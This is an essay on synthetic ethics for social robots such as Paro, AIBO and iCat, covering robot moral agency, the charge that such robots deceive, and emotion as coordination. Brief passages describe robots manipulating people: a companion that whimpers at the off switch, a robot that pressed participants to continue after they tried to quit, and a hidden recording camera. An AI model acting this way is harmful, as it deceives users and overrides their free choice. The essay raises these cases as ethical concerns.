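# Synthetic ethics for social robots: can artificial companions be designed to behave ethically?

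## Social robots and three kinds of robot ethics

Engineers design social robots to interact with people as partners and not only as tools. For example, hospitals and nursing homes use Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal, to comfort patients. It moves and coos when people stroke it and talk to it. Such robots raise moral questions about the people who make and use them, and about whether the robots themselves could ever behave well or badly. Synthetic ethics, proposed by the philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, is a way to work on these questions by building robots, observing how they and people interact, and using those observations to revise both the robots and the rules.

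### Paro, and what makes a robot social

The Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata began developing animal-shaped therapy robots in 1993. One of them, the robotic seal Paro, went on sale in Japan in 2005, in its eighth generation, and more than 6,000 have since gone into use in over 30 countries, according to the Japanese space agency JAXA, which lists Paro as a possible companion for astronauts on long missions. *Will the Artificial Intelligence Touch Substitute for the Human Touch?* (2024) describes its artificial fur over a hard inner skeleton and its software, which generates behaviour and recognises voices. Its sensors can distinguish a stroke from a blow. Samuel (2020), in *Paro, the baby seal that classifies as a medical device*, reported that the robot also shifts over time towards whatever behaviour its user prefers.

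Shibata (2022) describes Paro, a robotic seal, as a substitute for pets at home and for animal therapy in medicine and welfare. Japan classes it as a welfare device, while the United States and Europe class it as a medical device. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (2025) describes sessions with Paro and a second robot, Lovot, in Canadian care homes. The sessions lasted 5 to 30 minutes and involved one resident or a group. In another paper, Shibata cites a Texas prescription that gave a patient with depression 20 minutes with Paro three times a week for three months. Shibata also counted 22 Paros in daily use with Ukrainian refugees in Poland as of July 2025, and reports that the refugees' moods and anxiety improved. Shibata invented Paro, however, so this is not an independent assessment.

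Most researchers who define "robot" mean a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and actuators, such as motors, that let it act on those surroundings to perform a task. Nyholm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social Robots and Society* that a Roomba vacuum cleaner is a robot by this definition. It isn't a social robot, because it wasn't designed to deal with people in interpersonal ways.

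Dumouchel and Damiano set three requirements for a social robot in their book *Living with Robots*. It must be physically present, so that people can meet it face to face. The philosopher Craig DeLancey (2018), reviewing the book, contrasts this with a toaster, which people stop noticing. The robot must also have enough autonomy to adapt when somebody interrupts its work or behaves oddly. Finally, it must have some authority. Richard Baron (2019), in another review, gives the example of a robotic child-minder, which has to be able to say "George, don't do that!" without sounding scripted, because otherwise the child will take the instruction as a suggestion.

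All this serves what roboticists call social presence, a robot's capacity to give a person the sense of being with someone. Social presence differs from physical presence, which even a vending machine has.

Paro meets these conditions unevenly. It sits on a patient's lap and runs without an operator, unlike Kaspar, a robot for training autistic children that a person or a computer partly controls. But Paro does nothing when left alone, and the idea of authority hardly applies to a cooing robot seal. In an interview with Huby and Ervas (2025), *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*, Dumouchel places Paro close to "a glorified teddy bear". A dog and its owner can both attend to a passing fly or a thrown stick, whereas Paro has no interests beyond the interaction itself. Still, Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, count Paro among social robots, which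 they arrange in a triangle. Paro is at the corner for robots with lifelike looks and little social intelligence. Jibo, at the second corner, invites a social response through its social performance rather than its looks. Affetto, at the third, combines a human-like appearance with advanced social abilities. Robots can evidently be social to different degrees, and people contribute much of what makes interaction with Paro social.

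Anthropomorphism is treating or describing something that is not human as if it had human traits or states of mind. A child who says that her teddy bear is sad is anthropomorphising it. Scientists long regarded the habit as a mistake typical of immature people, but social roboticists see it as a resource and design machines to trigger it, which has led critics to accuse them of deception.

The term "artificial companion" is broader than "social robot". It covers anything artificial that is meant to keep a person company or give care over time, including social robots and conversational systems without bodies, such as chatbots. Dumouchel uses "robot" only for a three-dimensional object that moves in physical space and can change its surroundings, which excludes phone apps.

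### Agents, patients and competence

Suppose a patient loses her temper and hits Paro, whose sensors register the blow. She has wronged the robot only if Paro is a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong. If the robot's squeal then frightens the man in the next bed, Paro has done something wrong only if it is a moral agent, meaning a being whose actions can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them.

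Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are moral patients but not moral agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, whereas philosophers usually consider every agent a patient too. Whether this holds for robots is disputed, and Nyholm and colleagues survey the positions. Luciano Floridi thinks that robots can be agents but not patients. Carissa Véliz thinks they can be neither, because they lack consciousness and feelings, while many other writers on human-robot interaction think they can be both. Vincent Müller holds that a person who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner, but can no more wrong the robot than a pencil or a toaster. Others base a robot's moral standing on how people relate to it rather than on its inner properties.

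Moral competence, a third and more practical notion, is the set of abilities a being needs to recognise, judge, act on and discuss moral considerations. A being may have this competence only in part. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor proposed assessing a robot's competence the way people assess each other's, by comparing its decisions with human ones or by asking it for reasons. He preferred asking for reasons because humans disagree about ethics so often that a mismatch with their decisions would prove little. A robot whose justifications were as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker would have shown competence only in that area of decisions. Whether it would also deserve blame for its mistakes is a separate question, which is a reason to distinguish "competence" from "agency".

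### Three projects under one name

People use "robot ethics" for quite different projects. Moor uses it for making robots good ethical decision-makers. "Roboethics", a term Gianmarco Veruggio introduced in 2002 according to *Social Robots with AI*, began mostly as reflection on what the arrival of robots means for ethics and society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is often unclear whether "machine ethics" is meant to cover all of AI ethics or only part of it. It helps to distinguish three projects by where each one puts the ethics.

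The ethics of makers and users concerns how people ought to design, sell, regulate and use robots. On this view, ethical responsibility lies with the makers and the others who decide what happens to the product, while the robot is an object like a car or a drug. This kind of ethics covers, for example, whether a care home may use Paro to make up for a shortage of staff, and what the manufacturer should tell the family.

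Machine ethics aims to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines so that they can select the right action when no human is there to do so. Some definitions require only that machines behave acceptably towards their users, which would include ordinary product safety. Others require a machine to weigh the values of different people and explain its reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that there is one consistent notion of machine ethics, because the weak versions describe something that nobody would normally call having an ethics and the strong versions may describe machines that do not exist.

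Synthetic ethics places ethics in the interaction between people and robots. It aims to gain moral knowledge and find new rules, case by case, by designing robots and studying how people interact with them. "Synthetic" comes from the synthetic method in science, in which researchers study a process by building a working model of it. In *Emotions in Relation*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) contrast their approach with two others, one that measures the social impact of a technology and one that sets rules to control how robots behave, but they dismiss neither. They model synthetic ethics on Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which they take to mean close attention to what is new and a readiness to look for new rules when the old ones do not fit.

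Suppose a resident with dementia will not let go of Paro, a robotic seal, when her half-hour session ends. An ethicist who studies the makers and users of robots would ask whether the home should have offered her the robot and whether anyone had the authority to consent for her. A machine ethicist would ask what the robot should do, for instance whether its software should make it go quiet and sleepy as the session ends, and whether that would be a kind of deception. A researcher in synthetic ethics would want to watch the resident with the robot first. Perhaps she clings to it because it is the one thing that gets her neighbours to talk to her. In that case the home might change the seating and leave the robot as it is, a response nobody could have written as a rule in advance.

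The first project and the third differ only slightly. People still watch the interaction, alter the robot, and have to follow whatever rule results. Damiano and Dumouchel mostly change the timing. They object to taking a finished set of rules from outside and applying it to a finished machine, and they want the moral questions raised while the robot is still being developed.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

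Moor's article is useful because it sorts the machines themselves, and so gives the vague talk of "ethical robots" some steps to stand on.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. Moor's examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. The robotic seal Paro is also an ethical-impact agent. It does good if it calms a frightened patient and harm if relatives visit less because the patient has Paro for company, even though its program contains nothing about ethics.

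An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground and cash machines that pay out the right amount. A companion robot that stops its arm whenever a sensor detects a person in the way would qualify. Paro's fur has an antibacterial treatment containing silver ions so that patients with weak immune systems can handle the robot. This also serves safety, but it is a borderline case at best because the fur is a material and not an automatic response.

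An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. If a home companion robot's owner had a fall and asked it not to tell her daughter, the robot would have to weigh her privacy against her safety, perhaps by judging how bad the fall was. It could decide to keep quiet this time and tell her that it would call for help after another fall. Moor left open how engineers might build such an agent, whether by programming in a large script, training a neural network or letting a program evolve.

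A *full ethical agent* also makes such judgements, and it has the features that people usually ascribe to each other as moral beings, such as consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's prime example is the normal adult human. No companion robot of this kind exists, but one would keep the secret about the fall because it understood what a confidence is, and its owner could rightly feel betrayed if it talked.

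A machine can belong to more than one of these kinds, and the first two have bad counterparts. DeLancey describes a sales program called Stacey that telephones every day, pretends to have dropped the phone, gives a nervous little laugh and then tries to sell a holiday. In Moor's terms, Stacey is an implicit *unethical* agent, because its vice is built in. The charm that lets an artificial companion comfort a patient could also be used to sell her things.

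Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because he considered full agency too ambitious, at least for now, and implicit agency too modest. Machine ethics has this aim by its nature. Synthetic ethics studies how the robot and the person affect each other, so it does not need an explicit agent and can start with a robot like Paro, which has no moral machinery.

### Where synthetic ethics came from

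The proposal began with a grant application. Around 2007, Dumouchel, who had written a book on emotions, was teaching in Japan, and Damiano came to work there as a postdoctoral researcher on empathy. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that the rules of a large government grant required a topic slightly different from Damiano's existing one. So the two coined the term "artificial empathy", which they thought might appeal to the government, and it did.

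For nearly two years, they visited robotics laboratories across Japan almost every month. The robots broke down constantly, and even the researchers anthropomorphised them, saying that a robot didn't want to work that day. Dumouchel also noticed that the theories of emotion the engineers cited conflicted with the robots they were building, and that the engineers didn't much mind as long as the robots worked. Dumouchel now says that "artificial empathy" always meant a method for studying how people relate to robots and what is ethically at stake when they do, rather than a trait in the robot.

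The resulting book was published in French in 2016 and in English, as *Living with Robots*, in 2017. Its last chapter uses military robots to lead into synthetic ethics. An army might program its robots to obey the Geneva Conventions automatically, but commanders would want to be able to override the program, and only a few senior officers would have that power. Social robots face a more ordinary version of this problem, since fixed rules will sooner or later fail to suit the person they are dealing with. Baron takes this to mean that social robots will need to understand ethics well enough to think about the rules and occasionally challenge them. If that is right, the proposal must involve some machine ethics.

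Two papers then developed the idea. The 2018 paper answers the charge that social robots are a "cheating" technology and presents synthetic ethics as the alternative to condemning them all. In the 2020 paper, Damiano and Dumouchel ask whether robots can coordinate emotionally with people, instead of whether they can have emotions, and base the ethics on that. They describe the approach as still in its infancy.

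We can ask whether people can design artificial companions so that life with them goes ethically well, and whether the robots themselves can behave ethically rather than only appear to. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other. For example, Paro might do its patients only good while having no moral sense, and a companion that reasoned impeccably about promises and privacy might still leave its owner lonelier than before.

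## How robots lead people to treat them as partners, and whether this is deception

Designers make people anthropomorphise a robot mainly by giving it a human-like or animal-like appearance, or by making it move and respond as a living thing would. According to *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, roboticists work on the hypothesis that enough realism in either respect brings a robot to a "social threshold", the point at which people experience it as another social agent and feel inclined to treat it as one. If so, a robot could reach the threshold with a very lifelike face despite clumsy behaviour, or with lifelike behaviour despite having no face.

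### Appearance and movement

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori conjectured that people like a robot better the more human it looks, until the resemblance is nearly perfect and they suddenly find it repellent. Roboticists call this drop the uncanny valley, after the dip it makes in a graph of liking against human likeness. Damiano and Dumouchel attribute it to a mismatch between appearance and movement, as when a robot with an almost human face blinks too slowly or turns its head in jerks. Other explanations are possible, and the uncanny valley is itself a conjecture, though Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, cite studies in which children reacted badly to too much human likeness.

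The opposite mismatch tends to attract people. When an object that looks nothing like a person coordinates its movements with someone's, that person is inclined to respond to it socially. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, mention experiments in which people saw agency and emotion in moving abstract shapes, and even in a moving stick. Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that realistic behaviour triggers anthropomorphism more than human likeness does. Perhaps this is because people expect nothing of such simple objects and so can't be disappointed by them.

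Kismet, a robotic head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT, had ears of folded paper, lips of red rubber tubing and doll's eyes with false eyelashes. But it seemed to look people in the eye, changed its expression and babbled when they spoke to it. In *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues describe a ten-year-old girl who couldn't understand its babble, told it "I'm sorry, I didn't hear you" and patiently repeated her questions.

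Having a body adds to the effect. Berzuk and colleagues cite studies in which people gave a physical robot more personal space than a character on a screen, complied more readily with its requests and felt sorrier for it when it seemed distressed.

Some roboticists think that a robot's movement produces a more respectable kind of anthropomorphism than its appearance does. They say that a child simply ascribes sadness to a doll, but infers a robot's sadness from what it does, and so has some evidence for it. Damiano and Dumouchel call this argument "mildly self-serving". It also helps critics who say that social robots deceive people, because if a robot's behaviour is evidence of feelings, then a designer who produces the behaviour without the feelings has given people misleading evidence.

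### Between alive and not alive

Damiano and Dumouchel hold that people see social robots as neither alive nor not alive. Much of the early evidence concerns AIBO, a robotic dog sold by Sony. Kahn, Friedman and Hagman analysed what people wrote about AIBO in online forums in a 2002 paper. In a later study of 6,438 posts, *Hardware companions?* (2003), the same team found that 75% of the participants wrote of AIBO as a piece of technology, 49% gave it life-like qualities, 60% gave it mental states and 59% described some social rapport with it. At least 24% therefore described it as both technological and life-like. One enthusiast cared about AIBO "as a pal, not as a cool piece of technology", according to the University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids' best friend* (2002). Yet participants seldom thought that the robot deserved respect, had rights or could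 be morally accountable. People who post in AIBO forums are hardly typical of the public.

*Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, compared how 80 children, aged from nearly three to just over six, responded to AIBO and to a stuffed dog of about the same size. Each child spent time with both and answered questions while playing. The children's answers about the two were similar. On average, 25% treated AIBO as alive and 20% the stuffed dog, while 66% attributed mental states to AIBO and 64% to the stuffed dog. They gave the stuffed dog slightly more moral standing, on questions such as whether it was all right to hit it.

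The children showed AIBO and the stuffed dog about equal affection, but otherwise behaved very differently towards them. They tried to get AIBO to respond more than 660 times, for example by putting a ball in front of it and saying "Kick it!", compared with 180 times for the stuffed dog. They startled or drew back from AIBO 143 times and from the stuffed dog once. They hit, threw or squashed the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. They also made the stuffed dog hop about or gave it a voice, which they rarely did with AIBO.

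Kahn and colleagues suggest that robots like AIBO may belong to a new category, for which English has no word yet. Asking whether AIBO is alive or not alive may be like asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. This interpretation reads a lot into the children's behaviour. People also jump back from a lawnmower that starts by itself, and a child might handle AIBO gently because it is hard and looks expensive. But the study shows that what children say about a robot poorly predicts how they will treat it.

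In 2001 Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer at MIT, worked with Breazeal and the roboticist Brian Scassellati to introduce 60 children to Kismet or to Cog, a humanoid torso that could copy arm movements. Most of the children put the robots in the in-between category, concluding that they were "sort of alive", because the children felt they had a relationship with them. Both robots kept malfunctioning, and the children explained this by saying that Kismet was deaf, shy, asleep or speaking another language.

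Scassellati, who had developed Cog, then tried to demystify the robot for the children. For half an hour, he showed them the instructions scrolling down a computer screen, explained how Cog followed their movements, and let them control it. Turkle (2007) reports in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* that within minutes of this demonstration the children were again treating Cog as a creature and competing for its attention.

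The study was exploratory, and two of the researchers had built the robots. It also had no equivalent of the stuffed dog, so the children might have said some of the same things about any toy. Still, Turkle had been asking children about machines for decades and had noticed a change in how they decided whether a machine was alive. In the early 1980s they judged a computer toy by whether it could think. By the late 1990s they judged by their attachment to it, and spoke of "an animal kind of alive and a Furby kind of alive" (a Furby was a furry talking toy).

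### The deception objection

Turkle takes these attachments as a warning, and so do the British researchers Noel and Amanda Sharkey. Their objection to social robots can be set out as an argument:

1. Designers build social robots to show signs of feelings, such as affection and concern, that the robots do not have.
2. Users take these signs at face value and come to believe that the robot cares about them.
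3. The false belief harms users, above all children and frail older people.
4. It is therefore wrong to offer people such robots as companions.

Turkle supports the first premise with what she calls "Darwinian buttons". People evolved to treat anything that makes eye contact, follows them with its gaze or gestures to them as a creature to relate to, and designers can trigger this response with a camera and a few motors. In one of her cases, Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing home resident whose son had broken off contact, decided that Paro was depressed too, and comforted herself by stroking it and telling it that life was hard. Writing about a woman in this situation in the London Review of Books (2006), Turkle allowed that a pet might sense something of the woman's state, but insisted that "Paro understood nothing".

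The Sharkeys put more weight on vulnerability. They argue that a robotic carer exploits children's readiness to anthropomorphise and may amplify it, so that a child believes the machine sincerely cares for her. Berzuk and colleagues report that the Sharkeys, in their work on older people, also think it offends a person's dignity to engage with a robotic baby or animal as though it were alive. Robert and Linda Sparrow, who write on robots in aged care, add that people have a duty to see the world accurately, which makes even a comforting delusion bad.

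Turkle has a further argument that does not need the second premise. A graduate student told her that she would trade her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it produced "caring behavior", and that she would happily help to keep up the illusion. Nobody was deceiving this student, but Turkle worries that people will stop minding whether anyone is there. She contrasts the student with Richard, a former colleague whom a car accident had left severely disabled. One of his carers had pulled his hair and another had dragged him by his tubes. He said a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the cruel carer to a robot, because "that person who dragged me by my tubes had a story", and he could find out about it.

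### The temperamental jigsaw

In their reply, Damiano and Dumouchel mainly challenge the premise about belief. If a friend lends you a power jigsaw and says, "Be careful, it is a bit temperamental!", he is warning you to use it gently. You would misunderstand him if you concluded that he believes the jigsaw has moods.

Damiano and Dumouchel think that no literal statement could replace "temperamental". Your friend could list the conditions under which the blade jams and the precautions for each, but the more detailed his description, the more he would be dictating what you do. By calling the tool "temperamental", he leaves you to find out for yourself when to be careful, which shows that he trusts you with it.

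They extend this to people who say that a car breaks down "on purpose". While the car works, its owner explains what it does by her own aims, such as wanting to go to the shops. When it breaks down, she has to explain its behaviour by something in the car. She must now coordinate her actions with the car's, and her most familiar model for this is dealing with another person. On this account, anthropomorphism is a tool for interacting and does not require believing that the thing has a mind. They also deny that a robot's emotional displays are simply fake, because they regard emotion as a way for agents to coordinate rather than as a private inner state.

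Damiano and Dumouchel also object on practical grounds to calling every social robot a deception. On that view, a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills is wrong for the same reason as a sex robot that lets its user act out a rape, which leaves out what is specifically wrong with the sex robot. Engineers also can't learn from it how to build better social robots, only that they should stop building them.

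The jigsaw example does show that talking to a robot as if it had feelings doesn't prove that the robot has fooled someone. But it is a favourable case, because the two adults talking both know that jigsaws have no moods, and each knows that the other knows. The manufacturer also did not design the tool to seem moody. A person with a companion robot is often alone with it, and a company has designed its apparent moods to affect her.

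In *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, the philosophers Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022) argue that acting jointly requires each side to understand the other well enough, and that a person who projects her own attitudes onto a robot has not understood it, let alone been understood by it. If they are right, a user might be wrong to think of a robot as a partner even if she has no false beliefs about its feelings.

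### When somebody does form the belief

Damiano and Dumouchel concede that anthropomorphic projections will "in many cases" lead people to believe that an object has mental states like their own. They add that such beliefs may be true or false, and that people still disagree about which feelings to attribute to a lobster or a dog. This argument is weaker for Kismet and Paro, since the critics and the engineers largely agree about what is inside them.

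Festerling and Siraj review evidence that even young children who treat a toy as a person firmly distinguish imagination from reality. The University of Washington likewise reported that children who petted AIBO behind the ears knew it was not a live dog. For many children, then, the right description may be pretence, or something close to the jigsaw remark, rather than simple gullibility.

But some children do acquire false beliefs, and some of these come from the robot's design. A Furby started out speaking its own "Furbish" and switched to simple English phrases as its program progressed, whatever language its owner spoke to it. In Turkle's study of 30 children who took Furbies home, most were convinced that they had taught it English. They were wrong about what the toy could do, and the manufacturer had designed it to give that impression. At MIT, a nine-year-old still maintained after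 her session with Kismet that the robot had been born from a stomach and had parents.

Such beliefs can hurt the people who hold them. Jonathan, aged eight, had two older brothers who liked to beat him up, and he wished for a robot to confide in. He was sure Kismet would talk to him, and when it stopped talking, he decided it liked his brothers better. The jigsaw argument does not apply to Jonathan, because he meant this literally.

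The case is harder still when a person has dementia. Suppose a woman in a care home believes Paro is a live animal. She can't treat the seal's cries as a convenient fiction because she no longer knows they are one. Staff can correct her, but she may forget by the afternoon. This doesn't mean they should take Paro away. She might be calmer with it, or she might lie awake worrying that nobody has fed it. The Sparrows would object in either case, but someone who thinks a false belief is bad mainly because of its effect on the person would want to know whether Paro calms her or worries her.

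So the reply fails as a general defence, but it does show that critics and defenders have to find out who believes what, and what harm, if any, this does them. They can't assume that everyone who pets a robot is deceived or that nobody is. That suits Damiano and Dumouchel's case-by-case approach, but the people who design and hand out the robots are still responsible for false beliefs they could have foreseen.

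### Manipulation without a false belief

A companion robot might whimper whenever its owner reaches for the off switch. She knows from the manual that the whimper is a sound file, but she leaves the robot on because she can't bear the sound. She believes nothing false, yet the robot's manufacturer has got her to do what it wanted by triggering her reflexes instead of giving her a reason.

Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Berzuk and colleagues describe one in which a robot supervised people doing a menial task. Participants had been told they could quit at any time, but when they tried to, the robot urged them to continue. Nearly half obeyed, some after protesting repeatedly, and many of them thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Some said they carried on because a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so there was no point in arguing. They felt pressure from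 the robot as they would from a social partner, even though they were making allowances for it as a machine.

If anthropomorphism is a basic way of interacting that doesn't depend on belief, as Damiano and Dumouchel argue, then correcting people's beliefs will not stop it, which is a problem for the jigsaw argument. The children who saw Cog's program, for example, went back to playing with it afterwards. Their account therefore gives more reason to worry about manipulation for the same reason that it helps defend robots against the charge of deception.

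A robot's pretence of feeling is not necessarily the worst kind of deception. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes a robot that seems to have a capacity it lacks from one that hides a capacity it has. Painted eyes that cannot see may make people needlessly careful, but a robot that turns its painted eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording encourages people to be less careful, which Danaher calls betrayal. Berzuk and colleagues accept the distinction but think he takes fake abilities too lightly, because people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much.

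### Why telling people may not be enough

Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, argue that telling users how the robot works and letting them decide may not be an adequate remedy. They start from informed consent, which doctors and researchers must obtain before they treat or study someone. The person must receive the relevant information, understand it and choose freely.

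They think that social robots interfere with both users' understanding and their choice. A robot's appearance and behaviour do not match its actual capabilities, so users misunderstand the interaction. This may happen even after a clear explanation, because the appearance and behaviour still affect them. The robot can also influence the decision itself, because people tend to trust a computer's judgement as unbiased and feel an obligation to a social partner that they don't feel to ordinary software. If that influence is strong enough, the decision is no longer really the user's, however well informed she is.

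The law offers limited help. When two people make a contract face to face, courts presume that each is in a good position to know who the other is, but a robot with hidden sensors undermines that presumption. Berzuk and colleagues find a better model in the duty of bars to look after customers who have drunk too much, since a business that profits from lowering people's guard can't leave them entirely responsible for protecting themselves.

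Their main example is Nao, a small humanoid robot, in sessions with an autistic child. Engineers can explain the robot to the parents, though the parents may face a take-it-or-leave-it contract. The child may not be able to follow the explanation. He may become attached to the robot or tell it secrets without realising that it could be recording them. The sessions are meant to change his behaviour, so nobody can promise that the robot will not influence him.

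Berzuk and colleagues derive two design goals from this. The first is to narrow the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do. Since they believe every social robot needs some gap, they advise designers to be as open about it as possible and to confine it to matters that have little effect on the decision to consent. For example, a companion might purr without feeling content, but it should not close its eyes while it is still filming. The second goal is to protect the user's freedom to decide, especially about whether to interact with the robot at all, and the whimper at the off switch would interfere with that freedom.

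The argument is theoretical, and it may also apply to human nurses and salespeople, who smile on purpose too, though we don't usually say that their smiles make consent impossible. Berzuk and colleagues answer that a person who tries to influence you can be influenced in return, while a robot can't, and that the robot may be reading your face and your online history as it talks. This is a good reason for stricter rules for some robots, but it applies less clearly to Paro, which can do little with what it senses except move and coo.

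The goals are also harder to meet than they sound, because people respond to how a robot moves as well as how it looks. A manufacturer that wanted to be honest could give its robot a plain metal case, and people would expect less of it. But if the robot still turned to face them and responded to their movements, many would go on treating it as a partner.

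## Emotion as coordination between a person and a robot

People often treat a robot as a partner even though they know it feels nothing. Damiano and Dumouchel think this may be reasonable, because on their theory two agents can have an emotional exchange even if they don't both have inner feelings.

### Three ways to give a robot emotions

One way to give a robot emotions is to build a working model of human or animal emotion into it. For example, its software might contain a variable that represents fear. When something approaches quickly, the variable rises and makes the robot back away. Damiano and Dumouchel call this the internal approach. Its goal is genuine emotion, but emotional systems are extremely hard to model in any depth, and even specialists in the approach regard a faithful model as "a task for the future".

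The external approach produces emotional expressions without an inner model. Paro reacts when someone hits it, but nothing in it works like an animal's distress. Such robots are easier to build but tend to lack credibility. Damiano and Dumouchel see the split between the two approaches as a new version of the philosopher John Searle's distinction between strong AI, which would really think, and weak AI, which only simulates thinking.

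Other engineers concentrate on the exchange between the robot and the person. They try to create an affective loop, in which each one's emotional expressions shape the other's next response. *A Preliminary Study on Realizing Human–Robot Mental Comforting Dialogue via Sharing Experience* describes a version in which the user expresses an emotion, the robot responds with an expression of its own, and the user reacts and gradually becomes more engaged. The robot may have some inner mechanism for generating emotions, but its designers usually model this only loosely on animals, or simply invent it. Their concern is whether the person stays involved.

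### One turn of the loop

*Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail an emotional loop between children and a robot. The researchers programmed iCat, a Philips robot with a cat's face, to play chess with children at a Portuguese primary school. Suppose an eight-year-old girl playing against it has just lost her queen.

The software first uses visual cues from the girl, such as her expression, and the position on an electronic chessboard to estimate how likely she is to be feeling something positive or negative. This classification is crude and doesn't distinguish anger from shame or boredom. But the position helps the software interpret her expression, since a child who frowns while winning may only be concentrating.

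The software then appraises the situation from the girl's point of view and selects one of nine brief facial expressions for iCat. The software also maintains a milder mood, which stays on the robot's face longer.

Because the girl probably feels bad, the software also looks for a way to support her. It could have iCat tell her, "Don't worry, you didn't have better options", offer to suggest a move if she touches its paw, or play a bad move on purpose.

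The girl might smile, scowl or ask for the suggestion before she makes her next move. The software then assesses her expression and the new position, adjusts iCat's expression, and the loop starts again. It also uses its earlier interactions with the same child to choose how to support her. When she returns the following week, iCat greets her by name and mentions who won last time.

Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) had already tried an empathic iCat with 40 children, who saw it more positively than a version without empathy. But the researchers warned that badly chosen empathic behaviour could have the opposite effect. The 2014 paper describes an experiment by Cramer and colleagues that supports this warning. People who watched a four-minute video of an actor playing a game with iCat trusted the robot less when its empathic reactions didn't fit the situation.

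In the 2014 study, 16 children aged eight or nine played iCat once a week for five weeks. They rated statements such as "iCat was influenced by my mood" and "I was influenced by iCat's mood". Their ratings were about the same in the last week as in the first. In an earlier study, iCat expressed feelings only about its own performance in the game, and children's ratings of this mutual influence fell over five sessions. This suggests that responding to the children's feelings helped sustain their sense of mutual influence after the novelty had worn off.

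The evidence is fairly weak, though. The 2014 study had no control group, so the comparison is between two separate studies, and children tend to tell adults what they think the adults want to hear. The Portuguese children also rated iCat higher on "cares about me" than a sample of American children had rated their friends and classmates (2.75 against 2.27, on a scale from 0 to 3). But the American children were 13 on average, and the Portuguese children's answers to the questions about support were not very consistent with each other, so I would not conclude that a chess robot is as good as a friend.

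### Emotions as moments in a process

Engineers who build affective loops usually don't offer a theory of emotion. Damiano and Dumouchel do, starting from a gap in game theory, the mathematical study of how agents with partly shared interests act together. Game theorists ask how two players can coordinate to get what they both want, but not whom a player wants to play with. Yet people turn down profitable deals with someone they can't stand and accept poor ones for the sake of someone they like.

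Through gestures, posture and tone of voice, people continually influence how they are disposed to act towards each other. Damiano and Dumouchel call this process affective coordination. Each person's attitude partly determines the other's. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that whether two people like each other is therefore at first "undecidable". Their exchange of expressions settles the question, though one may end up liking the other without being liked back.

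People mostly coordinate with each other without noticing. Damiano and Dumouchel argue that they couldn't do all of it deliberately, because coordinating produces their intentions towards each other. If I needed an intention towards you to start coordinating, I would need another process to produce that intention, and so on forever.

In this theory, an emotion is a moment in the process that stands out. Two new colleagues might be stiff with each other at lunch, each taking the other's reserve for dislike, until one laughs at the other's joke and they both relax. The sudden reversal makes that moment an emotion. A moment can also stand out because the two have reached a stable attitude to each other, or because one of them still can't work out what the other intends.

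Damiano and Dumouchel therefore treat an emotion as a relational property. If John is taller than Louise, that is a fact about John, but he can't be taller all by himself. In their view, a sad person really is sad, but only as a participant in a process that involves others, though nobody else has to be the cause or the object of the sadness.

On the relational theory, a woman's anger is an effect of an exchange of expressions that includes her scowl, whereas most people suppose that she scowls because she is angry. Damiano and Dumouchel hold that "sincerity is consistency", meaning that an expression is sincere if it fits a stable pattern in the relationship, so that others can rely on it. On this view, an observer cannot test the woman's sincerity by comparing her scowl with a private feeling.

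This view of emotion conflicts with the everyday use of the word, and Damiano and Dumouchel welcome the conflict. They say that psychologists' excessive trust in the everyday word has kept them from agreeing even on a list of basic emotions, and that everyday ideas about emotion are no better a guide than everyday ideas about physics. In the interview, Dumouchel gives the example of "upset", which people use for anything from anger to sadness.

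Other researchers have moved in a similar direction without going so far. *Toward Affective Interactions* recommends paying less attention to recognising categories of emotion and more to how one partner's movements change the other's readiness to act. *Modeling interpersonal perception in dyadic interactions*, which is about robots that mediate between people, borrows the philosopher Jan Slaby's notion of "relational affect", an interplay of gaze, gesture and tone of voice. Using this notion means setting individual feelings aside, but not denying that they exist. The older view still dominates research on human-robot interaction, according to *Service robots for affective labor*, so researchers often test whether people correctly decode the emotion on a robot's face.

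### Two tests for a built model

If emotions arise between agents, a robot might take part in them without having any inside it. Damiano and Dumouchel use two tests to decide whether it does. The tests apply to models built by the synthetic method, which synthetic biologists use when they build artificial cells to find out how the first living cells could have formed.

A model has *phenomenological relevance* if it behaves like the thing it models, whatever the mechanism. It has *organisational relevance* if it reproduces the mechanism that the best theory gives for that behaviour. An artificial cell that divides because of some laboratory trick has only phenomenological relevance. An artificial cell could also reproduce the natural mechanism but do something that no natural cell does. Both kinds of relevance come in degrees, which is why Damiano and Dumouchel prefer them to a simple choice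 between real and fake emotion.

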